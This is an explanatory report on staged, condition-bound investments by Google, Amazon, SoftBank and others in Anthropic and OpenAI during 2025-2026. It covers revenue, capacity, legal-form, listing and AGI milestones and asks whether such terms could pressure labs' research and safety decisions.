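# Performance Conditions in Large Investments in AI Labs, and Their Effects on Research and Safety

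## Why AI labs take outside money, and how staged investments work

A performance condition is a contract term that holds back part of a promised investment until a stated event happens, such as the company reaching a revenue target or taking delivery of a certain amount of equipment. Venture investors have long paid start-ups in instalments on terms like these. In 2025 and 2026, investors used the same method on a far larger scale with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each accepted promises of tens of billions of dollars with conditions on part of the money. Both companies have also made public commitments about safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The worry is that conditional funding might conflict with those commitments.

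### What the money pays for

AI labs spend most of their money on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7bn in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5bn. About $4.1bn went on computing for research and training, $2.7bn on computing to answer customers' requests, and $2.9bn on staff and everything else. Epoch AI worked from press reports and calls the estimate somewhat speculative. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Their spending was similar, with research computing making up 45% of expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, compared with 42% at Anthropic.

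The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small fraction of that research computing, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest goes to experiments and other development work, so managers have much discretion over how to use it. Safety research on large models also draws on this computing, and all research competes with paying customers for chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

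AI labs' spending on computing has grown very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at $433m for all of 2023 and nearly $10bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has roughly tripled each year. Capacity rented at short notice is also expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $17.0bn in the third quarter but made an operating loss, after an operating profit of $974m the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0bn of short-term computing commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0bn non-cash charge for a donation programme. Labs therefore have good reason to commit to years of capacity before they know how many customers they will have,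 and few young companies can finance such commitments from sales.

Cloud and chip companies had reasons to invest that ordinary investors lack. A strategic investor, meaning one that also does business with the lab, gets some of its money back as orders. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, studied three such partnerships using documents that the companies had to hand over. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes terms that require the lab to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services. It calls this "circular spending" and notes that it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. The investor can also sell the lab's models through its cloud, and several of the deals give it a share of the lab's revenue.

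These companies can also lend their credit, which sometimes matters more than their cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a $34.5bn loan package that pays for Google-designed chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more of those systems go into service, agreed to cover most losses on $30bn of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part that Broadcom backs and wanted 8.5% on the part it does not. (The lenders without Broadcom's backing also stand further back in the queue for repayment, so the gap overstates what the backing is worth.)

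### From Microsoft in 2019 to the deals of 2026

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in or promised $13.75bn by October 2024. Google invested $550m in Anthropic early in 2023 and agreed that October to add up to $2bn. Amazon also began investing in Anthropic in 2023, and its announced total had reached $8bn by November 2024. FTC staff compiled these figures from public statements and press reports, and together they come to $24.3bn over more than five years.

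Google invested another $1bn in Anthropic in 2025. Late that year, Microsoft committed $5bn to Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $10bn (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Anthropic's valuation rose from $183bn in September 2025 to $380bn in February 2026, when it raised $30bn. OpenAI raised $122bn in March at a valuation of $852bn (Your AI Reference, 2026).

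Two deals made within about a week of each other in April 2026 brought performance conditions to wide notice. Amazon promised Anthropic $5bn at once and up to $20bn later, and Google promised it $10bn at once and $30bn later. The later payments depended on milestones. When ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* appeared, neither Google nor Anthropic would say what Google's milestones were. The conditional payments total up to $50bn, roughly twice what Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic by the start of 2025.

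Anthropic then raised more money without waiting for the milestones. It closed a $65bn round in late May at a valuation of $965bn. In November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3bn, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### An invented deal: $10 now, $30 later

The contracts behind these sums combine a few standard devices. A simplified example with the proportions of Google's deal shows how they work. A lab has 90 shares, worth $1 each. An investor promises it $40, paying $10 now and $30 once the lab's revenue over the preceding twelve months (its trailing revenue) reaches $20. Each payment is a tranche, or instalment, and the revenue target is a milestone. The investor sees how the lab performs before most of its money is at risk. The lab can show the promise to suppliers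 and lenders, but it can't safely spend against the remaining $30 because it may miss the milestone.

The first $10 buys 10 new shares out of 100, a 10% stake. The investor will probably ask for preferred stock, which is paid out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose a buyer later pays only $20 for the whole lab. An investor with preferred stock would get its $10 back first, leaving $10 for the other owners, whereas ordinary shares would have given it only $2.

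Those shares may also be nonvoting stock, which carries a claim on the lab's value but no vote in its ordinary decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes one such class, called Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Suppose the lab reaches the milestone two years later, when its shares trade at $2.70. If the contract prices the second tranche at the market price, $30 buys about 11 shares and the investor ends up with 19% of the lab. If the contract fixed the price at the old $1, the same $30 buys 30 shares and the investor ends up with 31%. So the price term can matter as much as the milestone, and outsiders often cannot see it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists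 several conversion prices among the terms that Anthropic blacked out when it published its financing contracts in October 2026.

An ownership cap limits the share of the lab that one investor may hold. Google's contract with Anthropic sets the cap at 15%, and Amazon's sets it at 12%. If the invented investor had a 15% cap and shares were priced at $2.70, it could take only about $16 of the second tranche as stock. It could still invest the full $30 through a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. It would convert $16 and leave $14 as debt until other people bought enough new shares to make room under the cap.

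Convertible notes can also make a lab's accounts hard to read. When the share price rises, the shares the lab owes its noteholders become more valuable, and the lab has to record the increase as a loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic lost $693m on operations but reported a net loss of $80.7bn. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes $80bn of the net loss to this effect and notes that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn over the same months.

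### Five kinds of condition

A contract can make a tranche conditional on almost any event. The conditions that matter for frontier labs fall into five kinds, which differ most in who can cause the event.

- Revenue. The investor pays once sales pass a set figure. Accountants can check this, and the lab can act on it directly through its prices, its sales effort and the timing of its releases. Google's $30bn works this way.
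- Computing capacity. The investor pays as chips or data-centre power come into service. Amazon's conditions are of this kind, and the trigger may lie largely with the supplier: Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit line that opens as Amazon itself meets delivery milestones.
- Corporate form. The investor pays, or pays in full, only if the lab changes its legal structure, for example by loosening a nonprofit's control over it. The lab's board can decide to do this but may need the consent of regulators and existing owners.
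- Stock listing. A right begins, changes or lapses when the lab's shares start trading in public. Amazon's credit line expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing.
- Technical achievement. Payments or rights change when the lab builds a system that meets some description, such as artificial general intelligence. Here the hard part is the description, and the contract has to name someone to judge whether a system fits it.

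The best-known conditions on corporate form, listing and technical achievement come from the investments in OpenAI.

A revenue condition most directly affects the choices that safety advocates care about, because shipping a product sooner is one way to meet it. A capacity condition that depends on the supplier's deliveries gives the lab much less reason to change its behavior, at least until the capacity arrives and the lab has to pay for it.

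### Four routes from money to decisions

Owners can influence a company by voting their shares. FTC staff found that some of the partnerships they studied left room for influence through board seats and consultation rights. At Anthropic, strategic investors have limited influence through votes or board seats. Class N shares carry no votes, a founders' share class holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

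An investor with no votes or board seat can still influence a lab through contract conditions. It can make $30bn depend on the lab meeting one numerical target, which everyone who runs the lab will know.

Dependence on a supplier develops more slowly and is less visible. The FTC staff describe contractual and technical barriers that make it costly for a lab to leave its cloud partner. They also found that partners could obtain confidential information about the lab's models, finances and customers while developing rival models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a lab may lack operational control of the chips its cloud partner uses to host the lab's models for the partner's own customers, and so be unable to move those chips to research.

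Needing another funding round puts pressure on a lab even when no contract sets a target. A lab that expects to raise money again in six months has to look like a good investment by then. How much pressure this puts on Anthropic today is debatable. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141bn and still had $131bn on hand in October 2026, before the listing brought in more. But it also has $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7bn falls due within twelve months of the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company could cover that year from its reserves, but it could not cover the $451.6bn due before the end of 2030 unless revenue keeps growing or new money arrives. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's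 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Alongside all four routes, labs face pressure from competition for customers, which is separate from investors' contracts. A lab that falls behind loses customers whether or not a tranche is at stake. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Mowshowitz still judged the growth poor because OpenAI and others had done better. A revenue condition might therefore add very little pressure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $9bn at the end of 2025 and a reported $65bn by the end of July, so a target that looked demanding in April could have been irrelevant by August. Nobody outside the two companies can check whether that happened with Google's revenue targets, because Anthropic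 blacked those out too.

Competition for customers might lead labs to hurry releases or favour products over safety research even without conditional funding. Showing that the conditions affect research and safety decisions therefore requires separating their effect from that of competition. Clear evidence would be something like a lab bringing a release forward, cutting testing short or reassigning a research team because a payment depended on it, at a time when rivals were not already pushing the lab to do the same.

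## Revenue and computing-capacity conditions in Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic

Google and Amazon each agreed in spring 2026 to invest some money in Anthropic at once and much more later, on conditions that the April announcements hardly described. Anthropic disclosed more when it filed its prospectus and contracts in October. Google's conditions depend largely on revenue, while Amazon's depend on computing capacity. By the end of November, Anthropic had probably received half of the $50bn promised for later. At least $10bn of this half came without Anthropic having to meet a milestone.

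### The April announcements

Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes the conditions on Google's later $30bn only as "performance targets". Google's first $10bn valued Anthropic at $350bn, the same as in Anthropic's February funding round, excluding the money raised in that round. Google also agreed to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity.

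Amazon's later $20bn depended on "commercial milestones", according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's cloud over a decade.

Google's "performance targets" were roughly sales goals, but Amazon's "commercial milestones" concern how much computing capacity comes into service.

### Google's conditions

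Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms in the October prospectus. Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March, some weeks before they announced it. Google bought about $10.0bn of nonvoting preferred stock, and Anthropic could request up to $20bn more through December 2030. Access to that money depends on Anthropic's trailing revenue and on conditions under certain computing agreements with third parties. (The $10bn difference from the announced $30bn comes up below.)

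Anthropic has to request this money, which was not obvious from the announcement. If it misses a target in a year when it has plenty of cash, it loses only access to money it did not want.

Trailing revenue also lags behind run-rate revenue at a company growing this fast. Run-rate revenue, the figure AI labs usually publicise, scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate above $47bn when it announced its May funding round. Its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, and Epoch AI estimates $4.5bn for the whole of 2025, so its trailing revenue at the end of June was probably no more than about $21bn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026, which puts trailing revenue at the end of September between $33bn and $38bn.

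If the target had been $30bn, Anthropic would have failed the test in June and passed it in September, even though its run-rate reached that level in April. The same lag limits what the company could gain by rushing a product. If a new model would bring in $12bn a year, releasing it a month early would add only about $1bn to trailing revenue on the day of the test, though that could still decide a close case.

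Anthropic blacked out the real targets, which US rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial, according to Rijo. But it discloses that it has historically exceeded them. The claim is probably accurate, because a company can face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. It's also unsurprising, given how fast sales grew after the two companies agreed the terms in March.

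The past record is a weaker guide to the later years of the agreement. If the targets rise each year, Anthropic could meet them all in 2026 and miss them in 2029 after a period of slower growth. Investors would probably also be less willing to buy its shares then, so the revenue condition could make Google's money harder to get when Anthropic needs it more.

Anthropic may have less control over the condition on third-party computing agreements. If one of those agreements had problems, Anthropic might not receive Google's money even if its sales were far above target. Google has an interest in such agreements because several of Anthropic's suppliers provide capacity that runs on Google-designed chips.

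Google can also defer the part of the funding that depends on revenue. If it can do so only after Anthropic misses a target, this right makes the condition milder, because Anthropic would get the money late instead of losing it. If Google can defer even after Anthropic meets a target, Anthropic cannot rely on having the money by a particular date. In both cases, Google has some discretion that a simple revenue test would not give it.

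The agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10bn of shares, at the same price as the public, when Anthropic listed. Any money Google spent this way would reduce the remaining $20bn by the same amount.

### Amazon's capacity milestones

Under its April agreement, Amazon bought about $5.0bn of the same nonvoting preferred stock as Google. It also agreed to provide up to $15bn more, which becomes available in $5bn steps as capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Anthropic are reached.

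Accounts of the filings differ on who has to reach the milestones. Zinner says Anthropic meets them, while Cape Fear Advisors says Amazon meets them through its deliveries. Both may be describing the same event, since Amazon has to install the chips and Anthropic has to take them up. The contract defines the milestones in units of capacity, and Anthropic blacked out those figures too.

If the milestones depend partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic accepts, the company has a reason to take more chips earlier than it otherwise would. It would then need revenue from customers to pay for them.

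In April, Anthropic said it expected significant capacity on Amazon's Trainium2 chips in the second quarter of 2026 and larger amounts of the newer Trainium3 later in the year, out of a total of up to five gigawatts. Some milestones could therefore plausibly fall within months of signing. With the listing complete, Amazon's offer lapses in about May 2029, more than a year and a half before Google's.

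Anthropic has a good reason to want this money, because much of it would probably begin as an interest-free loan. Now that Anthropic is public, Amazon receives shares when Anthropic draws on the offer, but anything above Amazon's 12% ownership cap stays as a convertible note, which pays no interest. Amazon is already at that cap. Borrowing $15bn at the 5.75% that lenders accepted on Broadcom-backed debt would cost about $860m a year in interest. Amazon would expect to make its return from the shares rather than from interest.

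### Amazon's older notes and the set-off right

Amazon made its earlier investments in Anthropic through convertible notes. Some have converted into shares, but the cap prevented the rest from converting, leaving $6.2bn of principal outstanding just before the listing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from the final prospectus that the remaining notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8bn.

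Amazon received about 293 million of the shares at the listing. The rest remain in new notes that convert at the end of each quarter as room opens under the cap. Amazon now holds 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, which is above the 12% cap, so the contract presumably measures the cap against a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6%. Amazon could waive the cap but has chosen not to.

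If any notes are unconverted at maturity, Anthropic has to repay the principal. Amazon can take the repayment in cash or deduct it from money that Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, which is called a right of set-off.

At current prices Amazon has no reason to use set-off. The remaining notes represent about $5.2bn of principal and convert into shares worth about $128bn at the listing price, so Amazon would surely waive its cap before accepting repayment. Set-off would become useful if Anthropic's shares lost nearly all their value. Anthropic would then probably be short of cash, and Amazon could recover its loan from money Anthropic was counting on. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That figure covers all the cloud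 marketplaces, so Amazon's part is smaller.

Anthropic's accounting losses will continue on a smaller scale until the remaining notes convert. In the first nine months of 2026, changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3bn of a $104.0bn net loss, according to the research firm Sacra, while operations brought in $6.6bn of cash. Anthropic still owes Amazon about 1.5 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price should add roughly $1.5bn to the reported loss.

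Amazon's existing stake may limit its willingness to use the remaining $15bn as leverage. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon, which had put in $18bn, valued its whole position at $238.7bn at the end of September. If Amazon withheld an instalment and damaged Anthropic's business, it could easily lose more on its shares than it saved. The stake also gives Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's growth, with or without milestones.

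### Why the prospectus shows $15bn less than the announcements

In April, Google's conditional commitment was $30bn and Amazon's was $20bn. By October, the prospectus listed them as $20bn and $15bn. The $65bn Series H funding round, which Anthropic announced on 28 May, explains most of the decrease. Anthropic said then that the round included $15bn that large cloud companies had already committed, $5bn of it from Amazon.

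Amazon's accounts show that Anthropic did not count Amazon's April payment again as part of the May round, although the immediate payments announced in April, $10bn from Google and $5bn from Amazon, also add up to $15bn. Citing those accounts, the investment platform INDmoney reports that Amazon invested $10bn in the second quarter of 2026, on top of the earlier $8bn, and had up to $15bn left to provide. Amazon had therefore paid $5bn under the April agreement and another $5bn in Series H, which reduced the $20bn to $15bn.

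The evidence on Google is less direct, because Anthropic did not name the source of the other $10bn. Some of it could have come from Microsoft, another large cloud company, which had promised Anthropic $5bn in late 2025. But a $10bn payment from Google in Series H would fit Google's figures very well. Rijo found $30bn of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets in the contracts, and the prospectus describes $20bn still available, with none of it drawn by 30 June. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reports a $20.0bn commitment to an unnamed "private company". That supports the $20bn remainder, but it doesn't prove how Google paid the rest.

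It's also unclear whether Anthropic met any milestones to get this money. Anthropic called it "previously committed" but didn't say what triggered the payment. Amazon's $5bn is exactly the size of one capacity step, and new Trainium2 capacity was due that quarter, so Anthropic may have qualified for it. Amazon may equally have chosen to pay early because other investors were buying into the same round. Anthropic's valuation had risen from $350bn to $965bn since April, so an investor who expected it to keep rising had a good reason not to wait.

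### The November listing

Anthropic first planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it set the price at $83 on 18 November and sell more shares than planned. The $81.3bn that news outlets reported on the first day of trading excluded extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The banks bought all of these shares, bringing the public sale to $93.5bn. Anthropic received $91.6bn of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November.

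Seven companies, including Google, also bought $26.0bn of nonvoting stock in a private sale at the same price. Google had not used its option as of a 2 November filing, but it then exercised it in full, paying $10.0bn for about 120 million shares. It now holds 13.4% of Anthropic. Amazon did not take part in the private sale.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google's purchase reduced its remaining conditional commitment from $20bn to $10bn. The purchase did not increase the total Anthropic could receive from Google, but it gave Anthropic $10bn immediately, without having to meet the revenue or computing conditions for that part. The remaining $10bn also implies that Anthropic had still drawn nothing from Google's offer between June and the listing.

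The chipmaker AMD did something similar. In July it had agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic's stock as the lab received and deployed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5bn of this at the listing, so it will owe Anthropic more money only for milestones beyond the first $2.5bn worth.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from the two sales after fees. Adding this to the $131bn that Mowshowitz calculated for October gives roughly $248bn in cash and investments, excluding anything the company has earned or spent since. The two figures are from different dates, but even if the sum is off by tens of billions, the conditional money is small by comparison.

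The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at $88.91 the next day. Anthropic receives nothing from trades between investors, so these price changes did not affect how much it had raised. Reports of its total value vary mainly because they count different shares. At $83 a share, Cape Fear Advisors calculate a value of about $1.10 trillion from the shares outstanding before the banks' extra purchase, and about $1.51 trillion after adding employee options, Amazon's remaining notes and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue.

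### The $25bn that still depends on conditions

The payments fit together as follows, if Google was the source of the unattributed $10bn in Series H.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate payment announced in April 2026 | $10bn | $5bn |
| Conditional money announced in April | $30bn | $20bn |
| Payment in the Series H round, May | $10bn (inferred) | $5bn |
| Conditional money left in the October prospectus | $20bn | $15bn |
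| Payment at the listing, November | $10bn | none |
| Conditional money left after the listing | $10bn | $15bn |

Anthropic does not appear to have drawn any of Amazon's remaining $15bn. Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $92.5bn at the end of both June and September, and the principal of its notes was still $6.2bn at the listing. A new payment should have increased one of these amounts.

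The remaining $25bn is about a tenth of Anthropic's estimated cash. In April the conditional money was $50bn, well above the $30bn Anthropic had raised in February, its largest round yet. If these conditions influenced decisions about research or releases, they most likely did so between the signing of the agreements and the end of May, when Series H brought in $50bn of new money from other sources. That period was short, and Anthropic's revenue grew extremely fast throughout it. Even then, only Google's revenue targets would have rewarded an earlier release.

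The conditions could become important again if Anthropic's growth slowed and its share price fell while it still had computing bills to pay. Anthropic might then value an extra $10bn from Google highly and find a revenue target hard to reach. Zinner points out that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. So far Google and Amazon seem to have paid early more often than they have held money back.

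## Conditions on legal form, stock listing and AGI in the investments in OpenAI

OpenAI's investors have set conditions on what kind of company it is, as well as on how fast it grows. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could have halved a $40bn investment if OpenAI had not changed its legal form by the end of 2025. Amazon agreed to pay $35bn if OpenAI listed its shares or reached an undisclosed milestone. Microsoft stood to lose income and access to technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human ability across most kinds of work.

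These payments no longer depend on any conditions. OpenAI changed its legal form in time, Amazon paid early, and in April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI ended the link between AGI and Microsoft's income.

### Changing legal form by a deadline

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The board had no duty to make money for investors, and it showed its independence in November 2023, when it briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

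OpenAI raised $6.6bn in October 2024 at a valuation of $157bn. According to press reports at the time, investors provided the money as convertible notes and could ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. This condition is harsher than withholding a later payment, because OpenAI would have spent the money long before October 2026 and would have needed new investors to repay the old ones, just after failing to fix the structure that investors disliked.

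SoftBank set a shorter deadline and committed much more money. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40bn at a valuation of $300bn, with $10bn due in April and $30bn around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, the second payment would have fallen to $10bn. SoftBank planned to pass on about a quarter of the whole investment to other investors.

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares. It said that investors putting in money on this scale wanted conventional equity. Critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation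 and removing the ceiling on returns. In December SoftBank paid the last $22.5bn of its investment.

SoftBank paid in full although the nonprofit kept control, which suggests that it needed less than OpenAI had first offered. Either the contract required only ordinary shares with uncapped returns, or SoftBank chose not to insist on more. The deadline probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than how, since OpenAI wanted ordinary shares for its later fundraising anyway.

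The deadline also gave bargaining power to everyone whose consent OpenAI needed, because each month of delay brought the company closer to losing $20bn. The attorneys general obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's authority before they let the change go ahead. Microsoft, which also had to agree, obtained a stake of about 27% and better terms on AGI. It's hard to know how much of this they would have obtained without the deadline.

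### Amazon's $35bn

Amazon's investment was part of OpenAI's $122bn round, to which SoftBank and Nvidia committed $30bn each. OpenAI announced on 27 February that Amazon would invest $15bn first and another $35bn in the coming months, once certain conditions were met. The contract gave Amazon more freedom than a deal in which OpenAI earned the $35bn by meeting the conditions, although the announcement is easy to read that way.

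Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the signed letter that sets out the terms, provides three ways for the $35bn to be paid:

- Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it liked before a listing.
- It had to buy all of them within five business days after OpenAI gave notice of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon blacked out the definition.
- It had to buy all of them if OpenAI gave notice of a coming listing. Payment would fall due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published its prospectus, whichever came later.

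Amazon could therefore invest before OpenAI met the milestones, which mattered only if Amazon preferred to wait. In Google's arrangement with Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic chooses whether to request the money and must pass a revenue test to get it.

The share price was also fixed. Amazon committed to buy 50,895,254 shares for almost exactly $35bn, or about $688 each, the same price it paid per share in its first $15bn investment. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, confirms that the same effective price would apply even if Amazon bought ordinary shares after a listing.

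With a fixed price, the listing condition was worth much less to OpenAI than $35bn. Suppose the shares had risen by half to $1,032 by the time of the listing. OpenAI could then have raised $35bn by selling about 34 million shares to the public, but it would have had to give Amazon 51 million for the same money. If the price had instead fallen by half to $344, the public would have wanted about 102 million shares for $35bn, and Amazon would still have had to accept 51 million. The condition therefore helped OpenAI most if the listing went badly. (Amazon had some protection here. If OpenAI later sold shares cheaply enough to trigger an adjustment for existing holders of the same class, Amazon's unbought shares would get that adjustment as well.)

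Amazon's obligation was to end on 31 December 2028 if neither event had happened by then. If another company agreed to buy OpenAI before that date, Amazon could choose to buy its remaining shares at the old price shortly before the sale closed.

### The conditions behind the milestones

Even after a listing, the investment would have depended on other conditions. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that the company had kept its promises and that certain statements about it were still accurate. Regulators had to approve the purchase where the law required it. OpenAI could not be bankrupt or under contract to sell itself. Amazon blacked out two further conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

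Those hidden conditions may be the part of the letter that best shows what Amazon wanted. On the same day, the companies also signed a cloud contract and a joint collaboration agreement, which let Amazon offer services built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also promised to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. If either company validly ended the collaboration agreement, Amazon no longer had to invest. GeekWire notes that outsiders can't tell how that might happen, because the agreement is unpublished. A serious commercial dispute could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $35bn of investment, regardless of what its models could do by then.

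Another hidden term is a "Specified Event", which OpenAI had to report within two business days of its senior managers learning of it. The letter also provides for a "Specified Event Termination", so the event was something that could end. It could delay a payment, and if it began before a listing and was still going on a year afterwards, Amazon's obligation would lapse. A lawsuit would fit this pattern, and Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal in early 2026, but this reading can't be confirmed because the relevant text is blacked out.

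If Amazon had refused to pay when payment was due, OpenAI could have asked a Delaware court to order the purchase. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the money, so the commitment did not depend on the cash held by the subsidiary that signed the deal. The letter capped damages at the unpaid part of the commitment. On paper, Amazon's promise went from fairly weak to strong once all the conditions were satisfied.

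### Did OpenAI meet a milestone?

Amazon almost certainly paid by choice. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing the quarterly filing of 31 July, reports that Amazon paid $15bn in the first quarter, $13.7bn in the second, and $21.3bn after 30 June. OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor published a prospectus, so the listing condition could not have required any of these payments.

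The instalments also make a secret milestone unlikely. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it bought about two-fifths of them in the second quarter and the rest in July. Amazon could have split a compulsory purchase if the law allowed it to buy only some of the shares at first, for example while it waited for a regulator's approval, but a voluntary purchase seems more likely, since the letter allowed those in any amount.

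According to *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, the newspaper found that OpenAI had met neither condition. People familiar with the deal told it that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. The old contract had given Microsoft near-exclusive control over cloud services for OpenAI's models, but the new one let Amazon and other cloud companies provide those services.

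If this account is right, the main obstacle was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, another investor, and that contract was not part of either public trigger. Amazon was buying access to OpenAI's models for its cloud customers along with the shares. Once Microsoft could no longer block that access, Amazon had much less reason to hold back its money.

Amazon has not explained its decision. It could have bought at $688 until the end of 2028 however high the price went, as long as OpenAI stayed private and the collaboration continued, so a rising share price does not explain the decision well. By paying in July, Amazon gave up more than two years in which to change its mind. It may have wanted OpenAI to have cash to spend on computing, including Amazon's, or it may have received something in return that neither company has disclosed. 张 puts Amazon's resulting stake at about 5%.

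### What the secret milestone might have been

Two days before Amazon and OpenAI signed, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the later money might depend on a stock listing or on AGI. The terms were still under negotiation, and Sharma's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* states that Reuters could not verify the report. The report was correct about the listing condition. For the AGI condition, Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* and observes that the term leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

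Altman's apparent denial does not rule out a condition that requires Amazon to pay when AGI is reached. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC on the day of the announcement, and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But he was describing deals in which an investor's rights end at AGI, as Microsoft's once did, not deals in which the investor has to pay at AGI. The filings refer to "specified milestones" in the plural, so the definition may well combine several tests.

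If AGI was the milestone, OpenAI would on paper have received $35bn for reaching it. In practice the reward would have been smaller, because an OpenAI that had convincingly built AGI would probably be worth far more than $688 a share, and Amazon would have wanted to buy anyway. Amazon's obligation to buy would matter mainly if OpenAI could meet the contract's definition of AGI but investors were unimpressed. A lab would also have the most reason to stretch the definition in that situation.

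### OpenAI's own listing

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI took its first formal step towards a listing by sending the regulator a confidential draft prospectus. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reports that the company set no date for the listing. It said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", and that filing early would let it list sooner if that proved best. It also arranged for employees to sell some of their shares, which eased one of the usual pressures on a private company to list.

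Three weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman wanted a valuation of $1tn, compared with $852bn in March.

Altman gave a different reason in September, telling *Fortune* that going public then would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" and that OpenAI did not feel pressure to do so. A researcher had just resigned publicly from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were moving too fast. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considers the safety concerns valid but wonders whether fears about the future are easier to discuss than present problems.

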